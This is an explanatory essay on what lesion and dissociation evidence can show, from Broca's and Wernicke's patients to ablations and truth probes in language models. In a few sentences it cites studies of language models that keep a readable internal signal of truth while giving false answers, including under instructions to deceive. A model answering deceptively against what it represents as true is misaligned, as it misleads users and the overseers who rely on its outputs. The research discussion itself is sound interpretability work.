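# What dissociations can and cannot show about where a language model's failures arise

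## What a dissociation is and what people infer from it

A dissociation is a result in which damage or another change to a system impairs performance on one task but leaves performance on another intact or much less impaired. Nineteenth-century neurologists used such results to argue that speaking and understanding speech depend on different parts of the brain, and neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have relied on them ever since. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, switches off parts of models and sorts the resulting faulty text into categories taken from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

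One finding about language models looks like a dissociation but is hard to interpret. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activations. Some disturbance to the model then makes its answers much worse, but the probe still separates true from false as well as before. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes a case of this kind in models compressed to save memory.

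The gap between a probe's performance and the model's answers can be very wide. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did follow, and the other half contained a single change of meaning that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. A probe on the model's internal activity ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This model had not been damaged, so it has no healthier earlier state for comparison. It is still tempting to infer, as with the compressed models, that the model has the truth inside it and that a fault somewhere else spoils the answer. Neuropsychologists have long argued about inferences of this form.

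### Broca's and Wernicke's patients

In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca took in a patient named Leborgne who could say only "tan". Leborgne died a few days later, and the autopsy showed damage in the third frontal convolution, a fold towards the front of the brain. Within months Broca had a second patient, Lelong, whose speech was limited to "yes", "no" and "always" and whose brain also had damage near the front. Both men still understood what people said to them, as Tremblay and Brambati (2024) recount in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*. On their own, cases like these form a single dissociation, in which damage impairs task A (speaking) and spares task B (understanding), and no case shows the reverse.

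Carl Wernicke, a physician in Breslau, described the reverse pattern in 1874. His patient Susanne Rother, who had had a stroke, spoke fluently but used wrong or garbled words, and she understood so little that some people thought she was deaf, according to *Language and language disorders*. Wernicke found damage in her left superior temporal gyrus, a fold at the side of the brain. The same monograph describes Rosina Peter, who at first only mumbled and later could not speak at all, but still understood speech. Her damage was in the white matter, the connecting fibres, beneath the region that Broca had identified.

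Rother and Peter together make a double dissociation, in which one case of damage impairs A and spares B, and another does the reverse. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, treat the observations of Broca and Wernicke as the classic example. Wernicke called the two forms of aphasia "irrefutable proof that two anatomically distinct centers for language exist" (translated by Roelofs, 2024, in *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*).

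The cases were messier than this. Rother had dementia, her whole brain had shrunk, and Wernicke admitted that his notes on her lacked detail. Another of his patients, Withold von Salmonsky, had a large abscess in the left temporal lobe but largely kept his comprehension, and Wernicke set the case aside as unclear. Almost 150 years after Broca's reports, a reanalysis of Leborgne's and Lelong's brains showed that their lesions extended well past the third frontal convolution. The contrast between the two kinds of patient has held up better than the original account of which brain areas support which language functions.

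### Why two patients are better than one

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his reasoning. People with damage to both temporal lobes do badly at telling visual patterns apart. Even if they can still tell objects apart by touch, Teuber pointed out, this would not establish that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because the visual task might simply be more vulnerable to temporal damage. That would be "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". If damage somewhere else impairs discrimination by touch but not by sight, the greater vulnerability of the visual task cannot explain both results.

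In memory research, a second patient challenged a model that could explain the first. In the 1960s psychologists generally held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could not form new long-term memories but could repeat six digits in order. The accepted model could explain HM's case, because the surgery might have removed something that only long-term memory needs. Patient KF had the opposite problem. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he replied that it was theoretically impossible. The accepted model did rule it out, and opinion moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

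Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places. Later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped that condition because they cared more about which components the mind has than about where in the brain each one sits. Davies also separates two questions that people often confuse when they talk about location: whether an ability depends on only one region, and whether that region serves only that ability. Brightness discrimination in rats, for example, depended on the visual cortex alone, but the visual cortex was not reserved for it. The physiologist Karl Lashley found that damage there abolished this learned ability and that damage elsewhere did not. Damage to the visual cortex, or to any other area of equal size, also abolished the rats' memory of a maze.

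Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", which was too strong. As early as 1968, Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, wrote of its "logical insufficiency". Davies takes the argument to be an inference to the best explanation. Separate parts would explain the pattern well, but something else might explain it too, such as a resource artefact, in which two tasks depend in different ways on one damaged resource.

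### What the inference assumes

The inference from patients to the normal mind depends on further assumptions, even when it is treated as an inference to the best explanation. Caramazza (1986) set out these assumptions in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*. Davies restates them, as do Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*.

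The cases of two women, Rother and Peter, combine into one argument only if their minds had the same components before their strokes. The assumption that people share one architecture is called universality. It allows one person's components to work better than another's.

The inference also requires the system to have separable parts. Fischer-Baum and Campana split this into two assumptions, that the mind consists of modules and that local brain damage can impair one module while leaving the others intact. "Module" here means only a part that does one job and can be damaged separately. The inference does not require the longer list of properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor attached to the word. It does require something like what the neuropsychologist Martha Farah called the locality assumption, that damage to one module does not disturb processing in the others.

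Finally, the inference requires that damage remove a part without reorganizing the rest. Caramazza called this transparency, and Max Coltheart later called it subtractivity. If the surviving parts took on new functions after an injury, the patient's performance would reflect a new system. Caramazza recognized in 1984 that such patients would then be irrelevant to theories of the normal mind.

Brains change after injury. Some patients with damage to a left-hemisphere region involved in reading show extra activity in the matching region on the right when they read. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that this need not violate the assumption. The old function may have moved, or a weaker existing route may have taken over, and neither possibility creates a new kind of function. Such changes do make it harder to establish where a function was located before the injury. If a function moves after a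 stroke, a researcher who sees the patient perform well may wrongly conclude that the damaged region never mattered.

### The parts of a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell$$

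Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. Part of the contribution comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a block of simple units called neurons. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this sum rather than replacing it, later layers can still use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

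After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token it could produce next. When the only permitted answers are YES and NO, as Villuri and colleagues show, the choice comes down to one number:

$$m = u \cdot h_L$$

The vector $h_L$ is the rescaled final state, and $u$ is the difference between the model's stored output vectors for YES and NO. If the margin $m$ is above zero, the answer is YES.

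A feature is a pattern in this internal activity, often a direction in the space of vectors, that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. A probe is used to detect a feature. The usual linear probe computes $w \cdot h_\ell + b$ at a chosen layer and outputs "true" when the result is positive. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples with known labels. Villuri and colleagues fitted their probe on 29 kinds of logical argument, tested it on a thirtieth, and repeated this until each kind had served as the test. This guards against a probe that has merely memorized the form of certain arguments, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. A probe may also track a property other than the one it is named for, a problem that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses.

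The classical cases compare two performances. Leborgne, for example, showed his comprehension by responding to what people said to him. The puzzle instead compares one performance, the model's answers, with a measurement of the model's internal states. That measurement is the accuracy of a probe, a classifier that researchers build and attach to the model.

Probes only observe. To find out what a part does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation is the deliberate removal or replacement of a part's activity, and it is the nearest thing to a lesion. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers set the output of one unit to zero, repeated a test of grammar, and recorded the change in accuracy:

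$$\Delta_t(u) = \mathrm{Acc}_t(u) - \mathrm{Acc}_t$$

Here $u$ is the ablated unit and $t$ is the task. A large negative value means that performance on the task depended on the unit. In one of the two models, each unit was an "expert", one of 64 small networks in a layer. The model uses eight of these 64 for each token.

Activation patching replaces activity rather than just removing it. Researchers run a model on "The opposite of hot is" and save its activity at one layer. They then run it on "The opposite of big is" and insert the saved activity at the same layer. If the answer switches from "small" to "cold", the inserted activity carried something that determines the answer.

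With these tools, researchers depend less on Caramazza's assumptions. They can ablate one part of a model, restore it and ablate another, so both halves of a double dissociation can come from the same model. A claim about language models in general still needs something like universality. An ablated model also relearns nothing unless someone retrains it, but its later layers receive altered input and may not work as they did before.

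Fluency is how well formed a model's text is, whether or not it is true. "Vienna is the capital of Australia" is fluent but false. Factuality is how often the text's claims are true. Researchers can measure fluency by counting grammatical errors, and factuality by checking answers against a reference. Perplexity, a common test for compressed models, measures how well a model predicts the words of an existing text, which is different from both. A probe's score does not measure factuality either, since a probe can score well on a model that answers YES to everything.

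### Three meanings of "where"

The question of where truthfulness "lives" in a model may be about where information can be read, where the model computes it, or where a fault arose. These three questions have different answers for the model that always answered YES.

Villuri and colleagues could barely read the verdict in the first few layers, where the probe's ranking score stayed between 0.50 and 0.60. The score climbed through the middle of the network and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. The verdict was still readable in the output scores, where the margin $m$ alone ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 89% of the time.

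That climb suggests that the model computes the verdict somewhere between layers 4 and 16, but we need an intervention to show which parts compute it. The probe read the verdict best at layer 18, but that layer may not have helped compute it, because the residual stream would carry a finished verdict through layer 18 anyway.

The model failed at the last step, where its margins were turned into answers. Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than invalid ones, but the margins as a whole were 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold between YES and NO, so every answer was YES. When the researchers moved that threshold, choosing its new position without using the kind of argument under test, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This result doesn't explain why the margins were so high, though the cause may lie in the model's training.

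The same difficulty arises with brains. Peter's damage was in connecting fibres, and a cut connection can stop a person from speaking even if the tissue that prepares speech is intact.

### Four conclusions from the puzzle

Suppose a probe separates true from false statements with 95% accuracy, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly. After a change to the model, the probe is still 95% accurate, but the model answers only 40% of questions correctly. Someone might draw any of four conclusions from this, each stronger than the last.

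1. This measurement did not change. The claim covers one probe, at one layer, on one set of statements.

2. The measured signal is not sufficient for good output. Whatever the probe picks up can be present while the answers are bad, so good answers must need something more. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) contains a similar result about word meaning. When researchers zeroed the activity of single layers in the model Llama-3.2-3B, later layers still broadly distinguished the contexts of an ambiguous word, but the model's predictions no longer did so precisely. In the older and smaller GPT-2, ablating any of the early layers badly degraded both.

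3. The fault lies downstream of the signal. On this view the model works properly up to the point of measurement and goes wrong afterwards. "Downstream" has to mean more than "in a later layer": the later steps must actually depend on the signal. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) leans towards a conclusion of this kind about models under instructions to deceive. Its probes could predict a model's answer from the middle layers onwards, and the researchers suggest that deception comes from a late change in the choice of words, with the factual content still in place. They add that probes cannot prove this causally.

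4. Truthfulness is located here and competence elsewhere. This is a claim about how the undamaged model is organized, and it has the same form as Wernicke's claim about two centres for language. It requires each function to have an identifiable place and the two places to differ. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a claim of this form about language and reasoning, on the evidence of ablations that spoil one and largely spare the other.

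## Two patients with opposite reading problems

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* treats two patients' reading problems as a classic example of a double dissociation. Regular words such as "mint" follow the usual English spelling patterns, irregular words such as "pint" do not, and non-words such as "slint" are made up but pronounceable. KT, a patient with brain damage, could read aloud all the regular words and non-words in the tests but only 47% of the irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. Neuropsychologists call KT's disorder surface dyslexia and WB's phonological dyslexia.

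The best-known explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech. They can recognize a whole word and recall its pronunciation, or they can convert its letters into sounds by general rules. Either route works for "mint". "Pint" requires recall, because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". An invented word like "slint" requires the rules, because the reader has no pronunciation to recall. KT's scores make sense if injury damaged the recall route, and WB's if injury destroyed the rule route. Davies points out that the model allows for such patients but does not predict them. Whether an injury can destroy one route and spare the other depends on how the brain implements them, which the model doesn't specify.

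The same scores also fit models whose parts work in series, each passing its output to the next. Combining proposals that Bullinaria and Davies describe gives one such account. An early part converts letters into sounds, and a later part holds those sounds ready for speech. Damage to the early part affects irregular words most, because exceptions are more fragile than general patterns. Damage to the later part affects non-words most, because their sound patterns are less stable than those of familiar words. Everything read aloud passes through both parts, so neither handles only one type of word. This account does not easily explain some patients who cannot read non-words but have no other difficulty with speech sounds.

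### One resource can look like two parts

Both of these explanations involve at least two parts. A resource artefact, as Shallice called it, requires only one damaged resource. Suppose that two tasks draw on a single resource $r$, such as attention or working memory, which runs from 0 (all lost) to 1 (intact). The scores on the tasks are:

$$s_1 = 40 + 40r \qquad\qquad s_2 = 100r$$

| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
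|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0.3 | 52 | 30 |
| Patient Q | 0.9 | 76 | 90 |

P and Q differ only in how much of one resource they have left, yet P does better on task 1 and Q does better on task 2, which looks like a double dissociation. The two lines cross at $r = 2/3$, so any two patients on opposite sides of that value will show the same pattern.

Part of the illusion comes from comparing raw scores. A healthy person, with $r = 1$, would score 80 on task 1 and 100 on task 2. P has kept 65% of the healthy score on task 1 and 30% on task 2, and Q has kept 95% and 90%. Both patients have therefore lost more on task 2.

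Rescaling the scores does not always remove the artefact. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) describe two tasks that draw on the same resource. Performance on the first falls in proportion to the resource lost, while performance on the second hardly changes until about 30% of the resource has gone. A patient with 75% of the resource left does better on the second task. A patient with 30% left does better on the first, because performance on the second has collapsed by then. This reversal can happen even if healthy people score equally well on both tasks.

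Q outscored P on both tasks in the table, which is a warning sign because a difference in a single resource could explain it. If both tasks depend on one resource, and neither score ever falls as the resource increases, the patient with more of it must do at least as well on both. Suppose patient A beats patient B on task 1. A must have more of the resource, since an equal or smaller amount could not have produced a higher score. A must therefore do at least as well as B on task 2. If B in fact beats A on task 2, a single resource cannot explain the results.

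In a crossover double dissociation, each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks. A crossover rules out a resource artefact of this kind. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves the same rule more formally for any two measures that both rise with what they measure.

The rule requires comparing KT and WB with each other on each kind of item. KT clearly beat WB on non-words. For a crossover, WB must also have beaten KT's 47% on irregular words, but WB's score of 90% covers real words of every kind. WB probably did beat KT on irregular words, because even if all of WB's errors were on those words, WB's score on them would have been as low as 47% only if they made up less than about a fifth of the list. The two patients therefore probably form a crossover, although different researchers tested them and their word lists may not have been equally hard.

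### Reversed association

The crossover rule applies only when more of the resource never lowers a score. Otherwise, one resource can produce a crossover. Suppose task 2 now scores $100 - 100r$. P, with $r = 0.3$, scores 52 and 70, while Q, with $r = 0.9$, scores 76 and 10, so each scores higher than the other on one task. Henson (2011) makes the general point in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that a single module can produce a crossover if one measure rises with the module's output and the other falls. This can happen for ordinary reasons, for example when one measure is accuracy and the other is reaction time.

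Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association. They defined it as any non-monotonic relation between two tasks: as scores on one task rise, scores on the other rise over part of the range and fall over another. Showing this requires at least three patients or conditions. According to Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, the pattern to look for is one comparison in which both scores change in the same direction and another in which they change in opposite directions.

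Suppose a third patient joins P and Q and scores 64 on task 1. If one resource determined both scores, this patient would have $r = 0.6$ and would score 40 on task 2. If the patient scores 90 instead, the three patients' scores on task 2, in order of their scores on task 1, are 70, 90 and 10. No single resource can produce this rise and fall if each task's score only rises or only falls as the resource increases. Researchers therefore no longer have to assume that both scores rise with $r$.

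A healthy reader can serve as the third case alongside KT and WB. Healthy readers do better than WB on non-words and presumably a little better on irregular words, so the two scores change together in that comparison but in opposite directions between KT and WB. The reading cases therefore seem to pass the stricter test too, although a single setting that works best at a middle value could still explain them. Davies describes a simulated network like this, in which lowering one setting favoured non-words and raising it favoured irregular words.

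A reversed association also establishes less than Dunn and Kirsner thought. They held that it could occur only if the underlying processes were independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process completely determines the other:

$$p_2 = -p_1^2 \qquad\qquad t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

Performance on task 1, $t_1$, improves whenever either process improves and the other stays the same. But as $p_1$ grows, $p_2$ shrinks, so $t_1$ rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on another task rises throughout, the two tasks form a reversed association even though the processes are not independent. Kadlec and van Rooij also found that a crossover alone rules out a single process if all the relationships run in the same direction.

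### Why a single dissociation is weaker

A single dissociation may show only that one task is more vulnerable than the other, as Teuber objected. Shallice gave the example of a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate system for each. Lashley found a similar difference between mazes in rats. Losing more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed their habit of running a complex maze, but their habit of running a simpler one survived the loss of as much as half.

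The puzzle about probes and language models is one-sided in the same way, because the model's answers get worse while the probe's accuracy does not. A probe only has to sort statements into two groups, which may be easier than producing a correct answer.

A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a theory that cannot explain it. Chater uses WB's disorder as an example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*. Some network models of reading cannot easily lose the ability to read non-words while still reading most real words, so one patient with this pattern is a problem for them, even without KT.

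### Grades and statistical tests

Shallice graded dissociations by how well the patient does on the better task. In a classical dissociation, the patient is within the normal range on one task and below it on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient is below normal on both but much worse on one. A trend dissociation is like a strong one, but with a smaller difference between the tasks. KT's dissociation is classical because KT scored perfectly on regular words and non-words. WB's could be classical or strong, depending on whether reading 90% of real words correctly counts as normal.

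Davies argues that the comparison between patients matters more than these grades for ruling out a single resource. Two classical dissociations do not always form a crossover, because one of the differences between the patients may be too small to be reliable.

The cutoff for normal performance can also make a deficit look selective when it isn't. Researchers often set this cutoff two standard deviations below the average of healthy controls. If a patient's true ability on both tasks lies exactly at the cutoff, and the measurement errors on the two tasks are independent, one score will fall above the cutoff and the other below it about half the time.

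Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks. In the worst scenario, the conventional criteria wrongly classified 55.1% of them as having a strong or classical dissociation.

The criteria that Crawford and Garthwaite prefer also require the gap between the patient's two scores to be unusual by the standards of healthy people. With a large control group, the basic calculation is:

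$$D = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks among the controls. A gap of one standard deviation gives $D = 0.71$ if the tasks are uncorrelated, which is unremarkable. If the correlation is 0.9, the same gap gives $D = 2.24$, because healthy people's scores on the two tasks rarely differ by that much. Crawford and Garthwaite's test adds a correction for small control groups. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) reports simulations in which their criteria kept the rate of false dissociations acceptable even when the control scores were not normally distributed.

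These criteria miss some real cases. In the 2006 simulations, the power to detect either grade of dissociation on its own was generally low to moderate. Patients with a true strong dissociation were usually more likely to be labelled "classical" than "strong", and Crawford and Garthwaite doubted that the distinction had much practical use. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping every criterion except an unusual gap between the tasks, which makes real dissociations easier to detect.

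Researchers who test many patients also have to correct for the number of tests. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* looked for patients with selective deficits for social or non-social concepts. It involved 56 tests, so it accepted only results with $p$ below 0.0009.

### The bias towards striking patients

That kind of correction works only if someone has counted the patients. Published case studies usually begin with a patient who caught a researcher's attention, so the record leaves out patients who did not. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* suggests that, in research on number skills, patients who have trouble with calculation are much more likely to become published cases than patients whose trouble is confined to other number abilities.

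Roelofs discusses data from 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73, so patients who were bad at one task tended to be bad at the other. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. A paper about those two patients alone would show an impressive crossover, and its readers would not learn about the correlation.

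Thirty patients make 435 possible pairs. If the scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.73, about a quarter of those pairs would have one patient who scored higher on naming and another who scored higher on repetition. Some such pairs are therefore expected, but the size of the gaps needs explaining. A separate route for naming would explain the patient who named pictures well, but Roelofs points out that it would not explain the correlation across the group.

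Bates and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often identify double dissociations by eye, without calculating how likely they are to arise by chance. In their own large samples of patients, they could also miss many real dissociations if they ignored the correlation between two measures, especially when the measures were closely correlated.

### Tasks that share almost everything

Chater argues that even a large, reliable crossover that is not the product of selective reporting would not show that two different systems perform the two tasks. The mechanisms for tasks A and B could be the same except for one tiny component that only A needs and another that only B needs. Damage to either component would produce a dissociation, and the double dissociation could be as extreme as you like. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but this does not show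 that people digest the two foods with separate digestive systems.

In this example, an injury can still damage two components separately. We can correctly infer from the crossover that the tasks differ somewhere, but not how much they share. Chater also gives examples in which neither task has a dedicated component. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write well with it. A person with injured legs can sit down to write but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from the workarounds available for each task.

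Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes a case in which two modules work in series and a person needs both to name any shape. The first module handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second handles ovals more easily than rectangles. Mild damage to the first module leaves the person able to name rectangles but not ovals, and mild damage to the second has the opposite effect, even though neither module is dedicated to one shape. Glymour concludes that if some tasks demand more of a module than others, patterns of deficits reveal little about the structure of the system unless researchers already know which tasks demand more. This is a weakness in the argument from KT and WB to two routes, because the serial account and the two-route model differ on which tasks demand more.

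A double dissociation can occur when the damaged system has no discrete parts. Shallice's example was two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. They form a double dissociation, but the cells that respond at these two positions belong to one continuous map.

### Inference to the best explanation

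Critics have drawn sweeping conclusions from such counterexamples, as in a 2000 paper titled "Why double dissociations don't mean much". Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychologists never relied on the rule these critics attack, which is that a double dissociation logically guarantees separate modules. Davies found hardly any text that clearly endorses the rule, and notes that a standard 1988 textbook warned against treating double dissociations as a "royal road" to the structure of the mind. On this view, neuropsychologists were always inferring the best explanation, as other scientists do.

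The historical claim is a little generous. Shallice himself complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". As an account of how the inference ought to work, though, Davies's reply is convincing, and it can be stated with Bayes' theorem. Let $T_2$ be a theory with two routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ the double dissociation:

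$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The fraction on the left compares the two theories after $D$ is discovered, and the last fraction compares them before. The middle fraction is the weight of the new evidence. Suppose the double dissociation is ten times as likely if there are two routes as if there is one, but earlier evidence had made the one-route theory twenty times as probable as the two-route theory. The one-route theory is then still twice as probable, even though the double dissociation favours two routes.

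Even on this defence, a double dissociation's weight as evidence depends on how well the rival theories explain it. When psychologists drew their theories as boxes and arrows, a diagram with separate boxes was often the only candidate that could explain a double dissociation. Simulated networks have since provided serious alternative explanations, so the same patients are now weaker evidence for separate boxes than they once were.

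The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Davies estimates $P(D \mid T_1)$ for one double dissociation at about 1.3 in a million, using an experiment that randomly damaged a one-route network. This low figure is little evidence against the one-route theory without a matching estimate for a two-route network, which Davies proposed but did not have.

The dispute continues. *Systemic neuropsychology* proposes that a double dissociation may come from changes in how a distributed system controls and recruits its parts rather than the loss of a module.

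In research on reading, the main rival to the two-route model described above is the "triangle" model, which links spelling, sound and meaning. It also has two routes from print to speech, one direct and one through meaning, but its direct route handles irregular words as well as non-words. Both models can explain KT's and WB's reading problems, so researchers had to look for other evidence to decide between them.

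Some patients have lost much of their knowledge of what words mean but still read irregular words correctly. These cases are a problem for the triangle model, which attributes surface dyslexia to damage to the route through meaning. Its defenders reply that patients differed in how much they relied on that route before they became ill. Coltheart called this reply circular and unfalsifiable.

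## Damage to artificial systems whose inner structure is known

Researchers cannot directly check how many reading routes people have, so the dispute between the two-route and triangle models depends on indirect evidence. They can, however, test their method of inference on a system whose workings are already known, such as an electronic circuit or a small simulated network. They damage the system, infer its structure from the pattern of failures, as they would with patients, and then compare the inferred structure with the real one.

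### A circuit with two tasks

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, studied a small circuit that performs two tasks on a stream of the letters a and b. In the repetition task, the circuit outputs each letter as it arrives. In the rehearsal task, it stores the letter present at one moment and outputs it repeatedly, ignoring later input. A control signal switches between the tasks. Chater and Ganis worked out the effect of cutting each wire or damaging each component. Five of these lesions would stop only repetition, nine would stop only rehearsal, and 16 would stop both.

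The obvious explanation is that the circuit has one module for repetition, another for rehearsal, and a switch that chooses between them. Damage to the switch would explain many of the 16 lesions that stopped both tasks.

In fact the circuit is a flip-flop, the component that stores a single 0 or 1 in a computer's memory. It consists of seven logic gates: two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates. If a stands for 0 and b for 1, the AND gates let the input through to the OR gates while the control signal is on, and the OR gates pass it to the output. When the signal turns off, the AND gates block the input, and the OR gates, which feed back into each other, hold the last value.

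We could therefore divide the circuit into a part that admits input and a part that stores it. Both tasks use both parts, because the circuit cannot rehearse a letter it never admitted, and a repeated letter reaches the output through the storage loop. On the usual reasoning, damage to either part should impair both tasks. So the double dissociation suggested two modules that do not exist, and it seemed to rule out the division into input and storage, which is the closest to the circuit's actual structure.

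Damage to a shared part can spare one of the tasks. One of the lesions that stopped only repetition left an AND gate stuck at 0. The output could then change from a to b but not back, so it stayed at b after the first b in the input. Rehearsal survived because it needs at most one change, provided that the circuit starts at a, whereas repetition needs the output to keep changing.

The circuit also challenges the idea that each part has a single resource, which damage reduces by some amount. Damage could turn an AND gate into any of the 15 other two-input gates. Chater and Ganis found that faults of equal severity, measured by the share of a gate's correct responses that survived, had very different effects on the two tasks, so the kind of damage mattered as well as the amount.

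### A Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor far more complicated than the seven-gate circuit. The Apple I computer used the 6502, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. Engineers had already photographed the 6502 and traced its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its main transistors. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

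They lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing it to stay on. After each lesion, they started each game and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

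If disabling one transistor in a chip stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a perfect double dissociation. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip has a transistor dedicated to each game.

No transistor in the 6502 was designed for a particular one of these games, because the chip is older than all three. It came out in 1975, and Space Invaders, the earliest of the games, in 1978. The chip was built to carry out simple operations that any program could use. A full adder, for example, is a group of transistors that adds two binary digits and a carried digit. A game is a long list of such operations. If one game's opening steps rely on an operation that the other two don't need, or don't need in the same way, losing a transistor involved in that operation will stop only that game. Jonas and Kording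 thought the pattern was unlikely to generalize to other games. A transistor that looks specific to Donkey Kong in a comparison of three games might matter for many others.

The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. The test covered only the start of each game, so some of the lesioned transistors may matter later in a game or in other programs. Others may matter only if they are stuck off rather than on.

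Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic, at every step. They could then have learned from the failures which transistors that operation needed. A game combines so many operations that they could learn little about any one of them from its failure. They doubted that neuroscientists could do much better, because a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation in the brain is extremely hard to find.

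Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity without damaging anything. A few transistors switched on and off at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A neuroscientist who saw this in a brain cell might say that the cell represents brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they presented was directly involved in setting the brightness of the next pixel, and they suggested that the relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game. A part of a system can therefore carry a readable signal about something without computing it.

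Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have far more redundancy than a microprocessor, with circuits that can take over when others fail. A chip also runs any program on the same fixed hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's own connections.

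The objection about hardware is a good one. A Donkey Kong transistor is an absurd idea mainly because Donkey Kong played no part in shaping the chip. If practice at a task had altered the chip's connections, some might have become specialized for it. Simulated networks that learn their tasks are a fairer comparison in this respect.

### Why regular words are tougher

The networks in most of these experiments have three layers of simple units. The input units represent, for instance, the letters of a word, and the output units represent its sounds. Between them is a layer of hidden units. Each output unit $i$ adds up what it receives from the hidden units:

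$$S_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength, or weight, of its connection to output unit $i$. (A constant term acts like one more connection.) A squashing function then turns $S_i$ into an output between 0 and 1. A sum of 2.2 gives an output of 0.9, and a sum of −2.2 gives 0.1. If the experimenter counts outputs above 0.9 as "on" and outputs below 0.1 as "off", the network answers correctly as long as $S_i$ is above 2.2 for every unit that should be on and below −2.2 for every unit that should be off.

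Training a network means showing it examples and changing every weight slightly to reduce the error. Because all the examples share the same weights, training on one word affects others. Bullinaria demonstrated this by giving a half-trained reading network extra practice on one word at a time and measuring its error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduced the error, because both words need the same changes for "-int". Practice on "pint", which needs a different vowel, increased it. Practice on "comb" had little effect.

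When a network trains on a whole vocabulary, the changes needed for regular words add up, while those needed for irregular words partly cancel out. The network therefore learns regular words sooner, and their sums end up further from the thresholds. It also learns frequent words sooner than rare ones, because it makes the changes they need more often.

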